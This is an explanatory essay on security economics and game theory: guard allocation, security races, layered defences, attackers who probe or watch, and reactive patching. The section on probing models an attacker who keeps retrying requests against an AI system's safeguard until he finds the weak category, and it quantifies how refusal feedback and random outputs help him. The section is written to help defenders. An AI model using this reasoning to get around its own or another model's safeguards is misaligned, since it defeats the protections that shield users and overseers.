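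Korzhyk and colleagues show this with three targets and one guard. The attacker gains 1 from hitting an unguarded target and nothing from hitting the guarded one. The defender gains 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at the first, second or third target, and nothing if he gets away. The targets are worth the same to the attacker, so the minimax strategy guards each a third of the time, which limits his expected payoff to two thirds. The maximin strategy guards them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. This guarantees the defender an expected 6/11 wherever the attacker strikes, since 1 × 6/11, 2 × 3/11 and 3 × 2/11 are equal.

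The defender can work out minimax from the attacker's payoffs alone, but it doesn't protect her own payoff, which is only 1/3 if he happens to choose the first target. She can work out maximin from her own payoffs alone, but it doesn't limit the attacker's payoff, which he can raise to 9/11 by choosing the third target. Advice to play "min-max" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the defender should limit the attacker's payoff or protect her own.

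Whether minimax or maximin is the better rule depends on what the defender knows. If the attacker can see the coverage and she is sure of his values, she can start from minimax and cover the third target slightly less than a third of the time. He will then attack that target, and her expected payoff will be almost 1. If she knows nothing about his values, this could go badly wrong, while maximin still guarantees her 6/11.

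### Separate defenders

If each airport terminal has its own owner, neither owner has a reason to count losses at the other. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of success at either terminal. A measure that cuts that chance by one percentage point at the north terminal saves its owner about £100,000 on average. About half of that saving comes from risk moving to the south terminal, so the two owners together save only about £50,000. The north's owner would still pay £80,000 for the measure, and the south's owner has the same reason to buy one. If both do, each pays £80,000 to save about £50,000.

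Bier calls this a security race. With many similar assets, the owners' combined spending can grow without limit, even though a single defender in charge of all the assets would spend nothing. An insurer that covered both terminals would bear the losses at both, so it would have less reason to pay to move risk from one to the other. Bier suggests that terrorism insurance could restrain excessive spending on buildings in this way, although the usual worry is that insured owners take too little care. Central government doesn't fully solve the problem, because an agency responsible for aviation may ignore attacks that it pushes onto the railways.

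Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, found a similar race among computer users. They compared the weakest-link rule, under which the least protected user exposes everyone, with a "weakest-target" rule, under which the attacker harms only the least protected user. The second rule suits a spammer who needs some machines but doesn't care whose. Under it, each user wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected user. No set of protection levels is stable, because the least protected user can always escape attack by spending slightly more than the next least protected.

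The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed strategy, and its cost follows from the model's equations. Suppose there are ten firms and one certain attack, which costs its victim £100,000. Insurance is unaffordable, and full protection would cost each firm at least £100,000. A firm that spends nothing is certain to be the victim and loses £100,000. In a mixed equilibrium, every level of spending a firm might choose must have the same expected cost, so each firm expects to lose £100,000. Of the £1 million total, £100,000 is the loss from the attack and £900,000 is spending on protection. A planner could leave one firm unprotected and have the other nine spend almost nothing, for a total of little more than £100,000. Better still, the unprotected target could be a *honeypot*, a computer set up to attract attackers that holds nothing of value.

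Under the weakest-link rule, the danger is that everyone settles at the same low level of protection, because nobody gains from being safer than the least safe user. In a large network, even a small chance that one user will stop protecting themselves can lead the others to do the same and rely on backups.

Organisations also ended up with too little protection in a simulation of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, simulated 5,000 organisations and 50 criminal groups, basing many of the settings on industry data. In each round, an organisation bought security, bought insurance or did nothing, whichever it expected to cost least. In all 100 runs, the organisations eventually lost everything.

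When a rule made every organisation spend at least 1% of its wealth on security each round, they still lost everything, but now mostly through security spending. With a 2% minimum, the attacks soon stopped, and the organisations kept much of their wealth while spending less on security in total. The difference came from how quickly protection rose. At 1%, average protection took about 600 rounds to reach a high level, and meanwhile the criminals lived off small, poorly protected victims. At 2%, it reached that level in about ten rounds, before the criminals had earned enough to pay for attacks on stronger targets.

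Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. But the criminals in their model pick victims at random and know only the average level of protection, so one organisation's spending doesn't divert attacks to others. It makes attacking any organisation less attractive, so organisations left to themselves spend too little. If protection mainly shifted attacks from one target to another, as in Bier's model, a compulsory minimum could increase wasteful spending.

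The organisations also optimised only for the coming round, so the 2% rule didn't beat a plan that looked further ahead. In the main version, their wealth never grew. When it grew by 1% or more each round, they outgrew their losses even with almost no security. Hastings and Sethumadhavan don't claim that the simulation is realistic, and the 2% figure is better read as an illustration than as a target for regulators.

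### Several attacks at once

The best place for a guard may change when the attacker can strike twice. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, there are two targets, and the attacker gains more from hitting the first when it is guarded than from hitting the second when it is unguarded. If he has one attack, he always hits the first target, so the defender should put the guard there. If he has two, he hits both, so the defender should move the guard to the second target, where it prevents more damage.

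When an attacker can make several attacks, the best defence against one who is watching can also differ from the best defence against one who isn't. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example that could describe an embassy and two warehouses that share one guard. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy | −10 | −11 | 1 | 3 |
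| Each warehouse | 0 | −3 | 0 | 2 |

If the attacker can see the coverage, the guard should spend two thirds of the time at the embassy and a sixth at each warehouse. Every target is then worth 5/3 to the attacker. If the attacker can make two attacks and breaks ties in the defender's favour, he hits both warehouses and the defender loses 5. If he can make two attacks but can't see the coverage, then in the Nash equilibrium the guard leaves the embassy uncovered and divides the time between the warehouses. The attacker always hits the embassy and picks one warehouse at random, and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

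A guard at the embassy is valuable for deterring the attacker, but reduces the damage by only 1 if the attacker comes anyway. An attacker who can't see the guard won't be deterred, so the guard is more useful at a warehouse, where he prevents a loss of 3.

With a single attack, the embassy would keep its guard in both cases. At the Nash equilibrium, the attacker would strike it with probability 3/5 and each warehouse with probability 1/5, which makes a guard equally useful at all three. With two attacks, he would have to double those probabilities, but the embassy's would then be 6/5, which is impossible. Even striking the embassy for certain isn't enough to make guarding it worthwhile. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the agreement still holds with several attacks if the best visible defence is the same as for one attack, and if none of the attacker's single-attack probabilities exceeds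 one when multiplied by the number of attacks.

### Systems that fail at the first breach

In many systems, an attacker needs only one breach. A thief with a single employee's password may be able to read a whole company's files. When every entry point gives the same access, the weakest is the one that offers the best chance of entry after allowing for the effort and money an attack takes. If a company has 20 entry points and each has a 95% chance of withstanding an independent attack, the chance that all 20 hold is only 36%.

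Clark and Konrad (*Asymmetric Conflict*, 2007) studied a defender who has to win on every front against an attacker who needs to win on only one. If there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even with an advantage on each. At equilibrium, the defender sometimes surrenders without a fight. Effort on one front is wasted if another falls, so a defender who can't hold them all may do better not to fight.

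Whether the attacker strikes one front or many depends on how force affects the chance of winning. Suppose the defender places one unit of force on each of three fronts and the attacker has three units. If the larger force always wins, putting all three units on one front guarantees a breach, while spreading them evenly only matches the defender on each front. But if each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the force there, spreading the units gives the attacker an 87.5% chance of at least one breach, compared with 75% for massing them, because the first unit on a front adds more to his chance of winning it than the second or third.

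When the larger force always wins, the theory predicts that the attacker will pick a single front at random, and laboratory players in the attacker's role did this more than 80% of the time. When each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the force, the theory predicts that the attacker will attack every front equally, but players still chose a single front almost 45% of the time. Whether an attacker should concentrate on one point therefore depends on the situation. Concentration makes sense if the attacker has only one attack, or if massing force works better than spreading it. An attacker who can make many attempts with little effort, such as by using a program to try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, has good reason to try them all.

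### Layers

Extra entry points help the attacker, and extra layers hinder him because he has to get through every one. If he passes layer *i* with probability *qᵢ* and the layers fail independently, his chance of getting through *n* layers is

*q₁* × *q₂* × … × *qₙ*

Three layers that each let through one attempt in ten would together let through one in a thousand.

In *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) applied this formula to a common design for company networks. An outer zone holds the machines that must be reachable from the internet, such as mail servers, and an inner zone holds the sensitive files. Attacker and defender each divide their resources between the two layers. If they are equally effective and both divide their resources evenly, the attacker has a 50% chance at each layer and a 25% chance of reaching the files.

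Suppose the attacker is three times as effective as the defender at the outer layer and equally effective at the inner one. At equilibrium, both sides put a third of their resources into the outer layer and two thirds into the inner. The attacker then has a 75% chance of getting through the outer layer and a 50% chance of getting through the inner one, or 37.5% overall. If the defender instead put two thirds of its resources into the weaker outer layer, the attacker's overall chance would rise to at least 40%.

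This is the reverse of the advice for separate targets. A defender with two doors has to worry about the weaker one, because a thief can choose it. An intruder facing two layers has to pass the stronger one too, so the defender can strengthen it further. Layers are closer to Varian's several walls, where only the highest matters, except that every layer contributes something.

The calculation assumes that the two layers require different skills. If the same skills work on both, the attacker can use his full resources at each layer in turn. If both sides are again equally effective and the defender divides his resources evenly between the layers, the attacker's chance of success rises to two thirds at each layer, and from 25% to 44% overall.

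A shared flaw does more damage, because the layers then fail together. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all three layers in the earlier example accept the same stolen administrator's password, and that otherwise they fail independently one time in ten. The attacker's chance of getting through is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

or about 2.1%, some 21 times higher than before. A fourth layer with the same flaw would barely change it. Tests of each layer alone would show a failure rate of 11.8%, and multiplying the three rates would suggest an overall risk of only 0.16%.

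An attacker who can choose his method creates the same problem even without a hidden fault. Layers therefore help most when they are weak against different methods. Suppose there are two layers and two methods of attack, and each layer stops 90% of attempts by one method but only 10% by the other. Averaged over the methods, each layer lets through half of all attempts, so the product formula gives 25%. The attacker actually succeeds 9% of the time with either method if the layers have different weaknesses, but 81% of the time if both are weak against the same method, because he will use that one.

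### Attackers who make mistakes or avoid effort

People don't always find their best option. Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, mention one model of this, *quantal response*, in which people choose better options more often but not always. In its usual form, the probability of choosing target *i* is proportional to

*e*^(*λUᵢ*)

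where *Uᵢ* is the expected payoff there and *λ* measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At zero he chooses at random, and as *λ* grows he comes closer to always choosing the best.

The earlier patrol left the attacker with £3.75 million at the port or the station and £3 million at the museum. If payoffs are in millions of pounds and *λ* is 1, he goes to the museum 19% of the time instead of never, and the authority's average loss falls to £3.61 million. The authority could exploit his mistakes by moving 2.5 percentage points of the patrol from the station to the port, but that lowers the loss only to £3.59 million, so equalisation remains close to the best answer in this example.

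Quantal response treats an attacker's mistakes as random, with worse mistakes less likely. But the laboratory players who massed on one front 45% of the time, when they should have spread out, may have systematically preferred to concentrate.

Attackers may also dislike risk. Qian and colleagues cite research suggesting that terrorist groups do, partly because their planners have limited resources. In their example, the attacker gains 1 from the first target or 2 from the second if he succeeds, and loses 1 at either if he fails. If the defender covers the first target 40% of the time and the second 60%, the attacker gains 0.2 on average at each. The usual solution assumes that he breaks the tie in the defender's favour and picks the second. But a risk-averse attacker prefers the first, where he is more likely to succeed. If a successful attack there would cost the defender 100, compared with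 1 at the second target, this small change in the attacker's preferences turns the defender's expected gain of 0.2 into an expected loss of 59.6. Guarding the first target all the time would limit the loss to 1. Qian and colleagues also proved that the defender can ignore the attacker's attitude to risk in a zero-sum game.

Some attackers may not respond to the defence. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) modelled a government that faces either a strategic attacker, who sees the defence and picks the best target, or one who strikes each target with a fixed probability whatever the defence. They used estimated terrorism losses for 47 US urban areas and the $675 million in federal grants that those areas received in 2004. New York accounted for about half of the expected property losses but received 7% of the grant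 money.

Shan and Zhuang compared the losses from wrongly assuming that an attacker is strategic with those from wrongly assuming that the attacker picks targets with fixed probabilities. The first mistake generally led to smaller losses, even when the chance of facing a non-strategic attacker was well over 50%. A plan for a strategic attacker limits the loss at every target, so a non-strategic attacker can't do more damage than a strategic one. A plan based on fixed probabilities may leave a valuable target open because the defender doesn't expect an attack there. The comparison assumes that both sides value the targets equally, so it doesn't solve the problem of unknown aims.

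An attacker can also pass over the most vulnerable point because exploiting it would cost too much. Suppose a hacker has a program that breaks into 30% of 1,000 computers, each worth £100 to him. He could write a new one that would break into 45%, at a cost of £20,000. The old program earns £30,000 and the new one would net £25,000, so he keeps using the old one even though more computers are open to the new attack. He would gain from writing the new program only if defenders repaired enough computers to bring the old one's success rate below 25%.

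## Probing: how an attacker finds the weak point

An attacker can aim for the weakest point only if he knows which one it is. He can find out by watching the defence or by testing it, but both take time and money, and either can get him caught.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an AI system has a safeguard that refuses harmful requests, which fall into 100 types. The safeguard fails 0.01% of the time for 99 of the types and 5% of the time for the remaining one. The average failure rate across all types is only 0.06%.

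If a single try gets through with probability *p*, it is stopped with probability 1 − *p*. When tries are independent, *k* of them are all stopped with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| How the attacker uses 50 tries | Chance per try | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All on one of the 99 strong types | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| On types picked at random | 0.06% | 3% |
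| All on the weak type | 5% | 92% |

The average failure rate is a good guide only to how an attacker who picks types at random will fare. He needs about 1,670 tries on average for his first success, while an attacker who knows the weak type needs 20. A tip that names the weak type therefore saves him about 1,650 tries. Without a tip, his first success is a strong clue, because there is an 83% chance that it came from the weak type.

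The formula fails when tries are not independent. Suppose 5% of the versions of a request always get through and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one version 50 times has only a 5% chance of success, but if he picks a new version at random each time, his chance is 92% again. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that worms and networks of hijacked computers make huge numbers of nearly identical attempts, so a target that withstands one usually withstands them all. He expects AI to make attempts more varied, and therefore closer to independent.

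A tester who tries each request once can't tell these cases apart, since the failure rate is 5% either way. The tester has to repeat each request to learn how a system would hold up against a persistent attacker. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an identical request may get a different answer the second time.

### When another test is worth its cost

If a success is worth *V* to the attacker, a try costs him *k*, and he has a probability *d* of detection that would cost him *F*, one more try is worth making only if

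*p* × *V* > *k* + *d* × *F*

Suppose a success is worth £200 to an attacker, each try costs £1, and nobody is looking for him. A try on a random type brings in 12p on average, so an attacker who wants one success and doesn't know which type is weak should give up at once. A try on the weak type brings in £10 on average, so an attacker who knows which type is weak would still profit if each try carried a 1% risk of losing something worth £500, which adds £5 to the cost.

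Searching can still be profitable if he can use the weakness repeatedly. With no risk of detection, the first success costs him about £1,670. If it reveals the weak type, later successes cost £20 each, and he is in profit after about ten successes.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who only watches. An, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, modelled an attacker who incurs a fixed penalty for each look at the defence. After each look he updates his beliefs about how often the defender uses each arrangement of guards, then decides whether to attack or look again. Each look tends to change his beliefs less than the one before, but the penalty stays the same, so eventually he stops looking.

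An, Brown and colleagues derived a limit on how long this can take. Let *M* be the largest difference, at any target, between what he gets when it is unguarded and when it is guarded. If there are *A* possible arrangements and he starts with no idea which the defender favours, then after *t* looks another can add at most

*M* / (*A* + *t* + 1)

to the payoff he expects. Suppose one guard can stand at any of five shops. A thief gains £10,000 from an unguarded shop, loses £10,000 if the guard is there, and pays £400 for each look. After 44 looks, the next is worth at most £20,000 divided by 50, or £400, so he never looks more than 44 times. If a look cost £200, the limit would be 94. He may well stop much sooner.

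### What feedback is worth

A failed attempt is more useful to the attacker if it shows him why it failed. Take again three independent layers that each let through one attempt in ten. If the attacker learns only whether he has passed all three, he needs 1,000 attempts on average. If he learns which layer stopped him, and can keep whatever got him past the earlier ones, he can work on one layer at a time, at an average of ten attempts each, and needs only about 30. A fourth layer would raise the average to 10,000 attempts in the first case but only to about 40 in the second.

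An attacker needs to know which layer stopped him and be able to reuse what got him past the earlier ones. Knowing that the third layer stopped him doesn't help if the passwords for the first two change after every attempt, because he then has to beat all three again.

Lohn gives formulas for both kinds of attacker. If *N* attempts are independent and nobody learns anything, the chance that at least one gets through *n* layers is

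1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᴺ

This is the repeated-attempt formula with *p*ⁿ as the chance of passing every layer. Adding layers can therefore offset a much larger increase in attempts. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each let through 43% of attempts keep the risk of a breach at 0.1% over five attempts. By the same formula, about 27 such layers would keep the risk at that level over five million attempts.

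For an attacker who learns and keeps his progress, the average number of failed tries is

*n*(1 − *p*) / *p*

With three layers that each let through one attempt in ten, the attacker needs 30 attempts on average, of which 27 fail and three succeed. The number of attempts now grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The defender can no longer rely on the layers to keep the attacker out, but they still delay him and give her more chances to catch him.

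### The chance of catching a learning attacker

Another of Lohn's examples has 15 layers. Each try has a 5% chance of breaking the current layer, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each failed try. When she detects an attacker, she removes him and repairs everything he has broken. An attacker needs 285 failed tries on average, and the probability that all 285 escape detection is about one in 2.2 million. Lohn concludes that even 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of achieving a single breach.

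This calculation assumes every attacker has average luck, but those who get through mostly need fewer tries than average. An attacker has about a 51% chance of breaking each layer before being caught, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of breaking all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is nearly 99%. Under the same assumptions, the defender would need 22 layers to bring the chance of any breach below 5%.

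Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after this correction. Each extra layer roughly halves the number of attackers who get through, so a modest number of layers can offset a very large number of attackers. But a defender who relied on the example's figure of 15 would be badly exposed.

### An attacker who has watched for a few days

Attackers can gather some information with little effort. Korzhyk and colleagues mention a terrorist manual which shows that much of the information used to plan attacks comes from public sources. Watching guards on the ground is slower, and an attacker may see only a few days of their routine. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of someone who drives past the entrances to Los Angeles airport on 20 days and attacks a week later.

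They found that more observation can make an attacker worse off. Their example can be retold as a warehouse where one guard watches two doors, with goods worth £1,000 behind the front and £990 behind the back. The thief starts with no idea which door the guard prefers. If he looks once, he sees the guard at one door and tries the other. If he looks twice and sees the guard once at each door, he thinks both are equally well protected and tries the front, because the goods there are worth slightly more. The owner can exploit this by having the guard favour the front.

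The table compares the owner's average losses under two habits, equalisation and the one that works best against a thief who looks exactly twice.

| Time at the front | Thief doesn't look | Looks once | Looks twice | Knows the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | £497 | £497 | £497 | £497 |
| 61% | £390 | £520 | £470 | £604 |

Guessing that the thief will look twice saves the owner £27 if the guess is right, but costs him £107 if the thief has watched for a year. An, Kempe and colleagues warn that this kind of strategy could backfire if the defender is even slightly wrong about how long the attacker has watched. An owner who equalises gives up the saving, but his loss does not depend on what the thief has seen.

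*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) proves that in zero-sum games, a defender who prepares for a fully informed attacker does at least as well against one who knows less. Her only loss is the chance to exploit the attacker's ignorance, and that loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k* as the attacker's number of observations, *k*, grows.

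The guarantee is weak when observations are few. With one guard who covers one target at a time and payoffs between −1 and 1, the proof limits the loss to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The actual loss may be far smaller, as it is in the warehouse, but the theorem alone doesn't show that 20 days of watching are nearly as good as complete knowledge.

The result also fails outside zero-sum games. In a counterexample from Blum and colleagues, an attacker values two targets equally. The defender gains 1 if she catches him at the first, loses 1 if he hits the second unguarded, and otherwise gets nothing. Against a fully informed attacker who breaks ties in her favour, she should guard each target half the time. He will then choose the first, and her average payoff is one half. But an attacker with an odd number of observations will always have seen the guard more often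 at one target, and will attack the other. He is equally likely to choose either, so her average payoff falls to zero. She can avoid most of this loss by guarding the first target slightly less than half the time instead of relying on an exact tie, because an attacker with many observations will then almost always choose it.

An, Brown and colleagues also studied games that weren't zero-sum, with five targets, one guard and random payoffs. Defenders who assumed the attacker fully knew their strategy did worst. Those who assumed he made a fixed number of observations did better, and those who worked out when he would stop observing did best. This order held even when the defender overestimated how much each observation reduced the attacker's payoff. But the model assumes the defender knows what the attacker believed before he started watching, which few real defenders would.

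### Misleading a watcher

A defender can sometimes arrange her guards to mislead an attacker who watches only briefly. Suppose one guard protects 100 shops, five of which are worth slightly more to a thief than the rest. If the thief knows how likely the guard is to be at each shop, the guard should divide his time almost equally, which gives him about a 1% chance of catching the thief. But if the thief bases his choice on only four days of watching, the guard can pick one of the five better shops at random each day and ignore the other 95. In four days he can visit at most four of the five, so the thief concludes that at least one is unguarded. The thief goes there, and the guard catches him one time in five.

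This example adapts one by Blum and colleagues. A thief who watched for longer would see the guard at all five shops, realise that the others were unprotected, and rob one of those without risk. The defender has little to lose here, because protecting every shop equally would have given each one very little protection anyway. At the two-door warehouse, where equal protection stops about half of all attempts, the defender loses much more by guessing wrong about the thief than it gains by guessing right.

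### An attacker who sees part of today's defence

An attacker may also learn where some of the guards are on the day of the attack. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies defences in which the attacker can see whether one particular target is guarded before choosing where to strike.

Their example has four sites and two guards. At sites 1 and 2, the defender gains 1 if a guard is there when the attacker strikes and loses 2 if not. At sites 3 and 4, she gains 2 or loses 1. The game is zero-sum. If the attacker can't see any of the guards on the day, the defender does best by guarding sites 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one third of the time each, which gives her an average payoff of zero. Many rosters produce that coverage, but her payoff varies greatly between them if the attacker can see whether site 1 is guarded before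 he strikes.

| Roster | Attacker sees nothing | Attacker sees site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs of sites, in suitable proportions | 0 | −0.89 |
| Site 1 always, with the second guard moving among the rest | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the first roster, an attacker who looks at site 1 learns where both guards are. Under the second, he learns less about the other three sites. Under the third, he learns nothing, because site 1 always has a guard. The third roster is the best one against an attacker who can see site 1, but the defender does a third of a point worse with it if the attacker can't.

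A single coverage number for each target is therefore no longer enough to describe a good defence, because the defender also has to choose which targets to guard together. Xu and colleagues showed that finding the best combination is computationally hard in general. They tested simpler methods on random games with 20 targets and 10 guards, and on data from Los Angeles airport. Compared with the usual way of drawing up rosters, the best plan cut the loss from leakage by about half in the random games and about a third on the airport data. When any target might leak, they got nearly the same benefit by keeping the usual coverage numbers and randomising as much as possible which targets were guarded together.

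The leak matters only if the attacker can act on it immediately. An, Kempe and colleagues assume that he can't, because a complex attack takes too long to prepare and is hard to redirect at the last minute. That assumption may fit a bombing planned over months better than an intrusion into a computer network, where an attacker can often change course in seconds.

Randomising doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees every guard before he strikes, as when the thief could look through the warehouse window. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) points out that the defender's average result is then a weighted average of what she would get from each fixed arrangement. Her average therefore can't be better than the result of the best fixed arrangement.

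Moving patrols are different, because seeing one pass doesn't necessarily reveal when the next will come. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) compares undercover patrols with uniformed ones, which an attacker can watch before timing his attack. It shows that uniformed patrols sent at suitably random intervals can detect the attacker with the same probability as undercover ones.

In some defences, an attacker can see some of the defender's choices but not others. He may see that an officer has left the gate without knowing whether she is in the vault or off duty. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) shows that the defender's best strategy is hard to compute in such cases, but much easier in a version of the model where the defender can also send signals.

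### Making probing harder

A limit on the number of tries works well against an attacker who is still searching for the weak point but poorly against one who already knows it. With the 100 types of request, a limit of 50 tries gives the searcher a 3% chance of success and the informed attacker a 92% chance. To keep the informed attacker's chance below 10%, the company would have to allow only two tries. The limit also has to be hard to evade, because if it applies to each account separately, a searcher can use 34 accounts to get the 1,670 or so tries he needs on average. Limits on speed alone do little against patient attackers, and Lohn notes that many already work slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

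Banning accounts makes each failure more expensive. Suppose a failed try has a 5% chance of leading to a ban and a new account costs £20. A searcher loses about 83 accounts before his first success, at a cost of nearly £1,700, while an attacker who already knows the weak type loses about one account per success. Bans can therefore make searching unprofitable without deterring attackers who know the weak type. Honest users can also be banned when their harmless requests look suspicious.

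A banned attacker still remembers what he has learned. Detection is more powerful in Lohn's model because the defender studies her records after each detection and repairs every layer the attacker had broken, so he must start again. These repairs may also stop other attackers who had found the same flaws, a benefit Lohn doesn't count. An AI company could do the same by using the banned account's requests to find and fix the weak type.

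An attacker learns less from each failed attempt when refusals are less informative. In the system with three layers, giving the same reply whichever layer stopped the attempt could mean the attacker needs closer to 1,000 tries than 30. Refusals can also reveal the weak type of request. Suppose they show that the safeguard nearly failed in half of all tries on the weak type but only 1% of tries on the others. An attacker who went through the types in turn and retested any that showed this sign would usually find the weak type in fewer than 200 tries. But vague refusals also prevent honest users from learning what to change.

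Randomising the defence makes the attacker's knowledge go out of date, but it can also give him more chances. A fixed filter that blocks a request once will block it every time. If the filter has a 5% chance of letting each request through, an attacker who sends the same request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. Changing the defence at intervals avoids giving him a new chance with every try, but lets him learn between changes.

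How often the defender should change her configuration depends on how quickly the attacker learns to break into it. In the model by Li and colleagues, he gains nothing until he has broken into the current configuration, and he loses his access when she changes it. If he needs six days to break in, he gets two days of access when she changes it every eight days and none when she changes it every five. Because the time he needs varies and each change uses resources, she may do better to accept an occasional break-in than to try to prevent them all. Li and colleagues also assume that he knows the previous configuration and how long the current one will last, so the next one has to be hard to predict.

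## Fixing one weakness and moving the attack to the next

After an attacker exploits a weak point, the defender can repair it. The attacker then moves to the next weakest point, and the defender repairs that one too. Böhme and Moore give the example of spammers and phishing gangs, who gather at the most careless internet providers and leave only when a provider cleans up or shuts down. Whether such repairs make anyone safer depends on how much harder the next weak point is to attack and how many remain.

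### Repairing as the attacks come

In Böhme and Moore's model, the iterated weakest link, a firm faces *n* threats and can block each one with a matching defence. The firm ranks the threats by their expected cost to the attacker, but only the attacker knows the true costs. Each round, the firm chooses its defences, and the attacker then uses the cheapest unblocked threat if it is profitable.

The numerical example has 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that costs $1,000 more than the last. The firm's asset is worth $1 million and earns 5% a round, and each attack costs the firm $25,000.

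If the firm's estimates are exact, it knows that eleven threats cost the attacker $25,000 or less to carry out. It should block all eleven, because if it blocked only five, he would use the sixth and still take $25,000. The published results are consistent with the first defence costing $1,000 a round and each further defence costing $100 more than the one before, which comes to $16,500 for eleven. That spending saves $25,000, a return of 51.5%.

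The table shows what happens when the firm is less sure. Uncertainty is the standard deviation of the true costs around the estimates. A firm with a one-off choice keeps the same defences in every round, while a firm with a staged choice can add a defence after each attack. The last column, calculated from the others, is average spending plus average losses.

| Uncertainty | Choice | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending | Total cost per round |
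|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | $16,500 |
| $1,000 | One-off | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | $19,200 |
| $1,000 | Staged | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% | $16,900 |
| $4,000 | One-off | 0 | 100% | – | $25,000 |
| $4,000 | Staged | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% | $19,500 |
| $8,000 | One-off | 0 | 100% | – | $25,000 |
| $8,000 | Staged | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% | $22,300 |

A little uncertainty makes the one-off defender buy more defences. With eleven defences, the next threat has an expected cost of $26,000, but there is about a one-in-six chance that its true cost is below $25,000, in which case the attacker will use it in every round. A twelfth defence is worth buying because it costs $2,100 a round and cuts the average loss by about $3,900.

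When uncertainty rises to a standard deviation of $4,000, the one-off defender does best to buy no defences and lose $25,000 every round. Twelve defences would cost $18,600 a round and still leave about a two-in-three chance that one of the other thirteen threats is profitable, and adding more would cost too much.

The staged defender can do better because the attacker shows it which threats are real. At the lower level of uncertainty, it starts with nine defences and suffers an average of 1.5 attacks over 25 rounds, compared with 0.6 for the one-off defender. But its average spending falls from $18,600 to about $15,400 a round, which more than offsets the extra losses. Böhme and Moore therefore suggest that some breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures.

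### When waiting is a mistake

Suppose, for example, that a firm has ten suspected weaknesses. Criminals could profit from two of them, but the firm can't tell which two. Each repair costs £10,000 and each attack costs the firm £25,000. Repairing everything would cost £100,000. If the firm instead waits and repairs each weakness only after it is attacked, it suffers two attacks and makes two repairs, for a total of £70,000. Waiting is cheaper as long as each attack costs less than £40,000.

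If an attack would cost £1 million, waiting would cost just over £2 million. The first attack might also bankrupt the firm or kill people, leaving no later round in which to use the lesson.

Waiting can also benefit the firm but harm others. If each attack costs the firm's customers another £50,000, the firm still saves £30,000 by waiting, but the firm and its customers together lose £170,000 instead of £100,000. Böhme and Moore count only the firm's own costs, and they accept that governments may need to correct for the costs to others.

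The firm must also notice the attacks and be able to respond cheaply. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the firm may not learn that it has anything to repair. If each change to the defences requires a large investment, the firm has more reason to get them right at the start. When Böhme and Moore added such costs to their model, the staged defender bought more protection in advance at moderate levels of uncertainty.

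A defender who expects some attacks to succeed also has to set aside resources for recovery. Paarporn and Xu, in *Preventive-Reactive Defense Tradeoffs in Resource Allocation Contests*, model a defender who divides one budget between preventing breaches and recovering from them. If she spends *x* on preventing a breach of a computer and the attacker spends *y* on causing one, he succeeds with probability *y*/(*x* + *y*). Suppose she has four units to protect a single computer, which takes five days to recover if she spends nothing on recovery and 1.8 days if she spends all four units on it. Under their formulas, she minimises the average time lost by putting about a third of the budget into recovery if the attacker has one unit, and more than nine tenths if he has ten. The recovery share rises because her four units do little to keep out the stronger attacker but can still shorten the repair.

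### Learning from past attacks

Many security specialists think purely reactive defence only addresses the latest bug. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) examines how well a defender could do by reacting to the whole history of attacks.

In this model, the defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system. Money spent on a route raises the attacker's cost of using it but never closes it. The same money raises his cost less on a route with a larger *attack surface*, just as a wide corridor needs more bricks than a narrow one for a wall of the same height. The defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, and she discovers each route only when he uses it.

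She gives each route a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. A route with attack surface *w* that attackers have used *m* times has the weight

(1/*β*)^(*m*/*w*)

where *β* is a number between zero and one that controls how strongly she reacts. Suppose *β* is one half and every surface is 1, so each attack doubles a route's weight. After an attack on route A, the whole budget goes there. An attack on route B then makes the split equal. If the next two attacks are on A, its share rises to 67% and then to 80%. A route that nobody has used gets nothing.

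With a fixed *β*, she would keep making large changes no matter how much history she had. Barth and colleagues therefore move *β* closer to one as attacks accumulate. With two known routes, their formula multiplies a route's weight by about 1.68 for each attack on it after two attacks in total, but by only 1.12 after 100.

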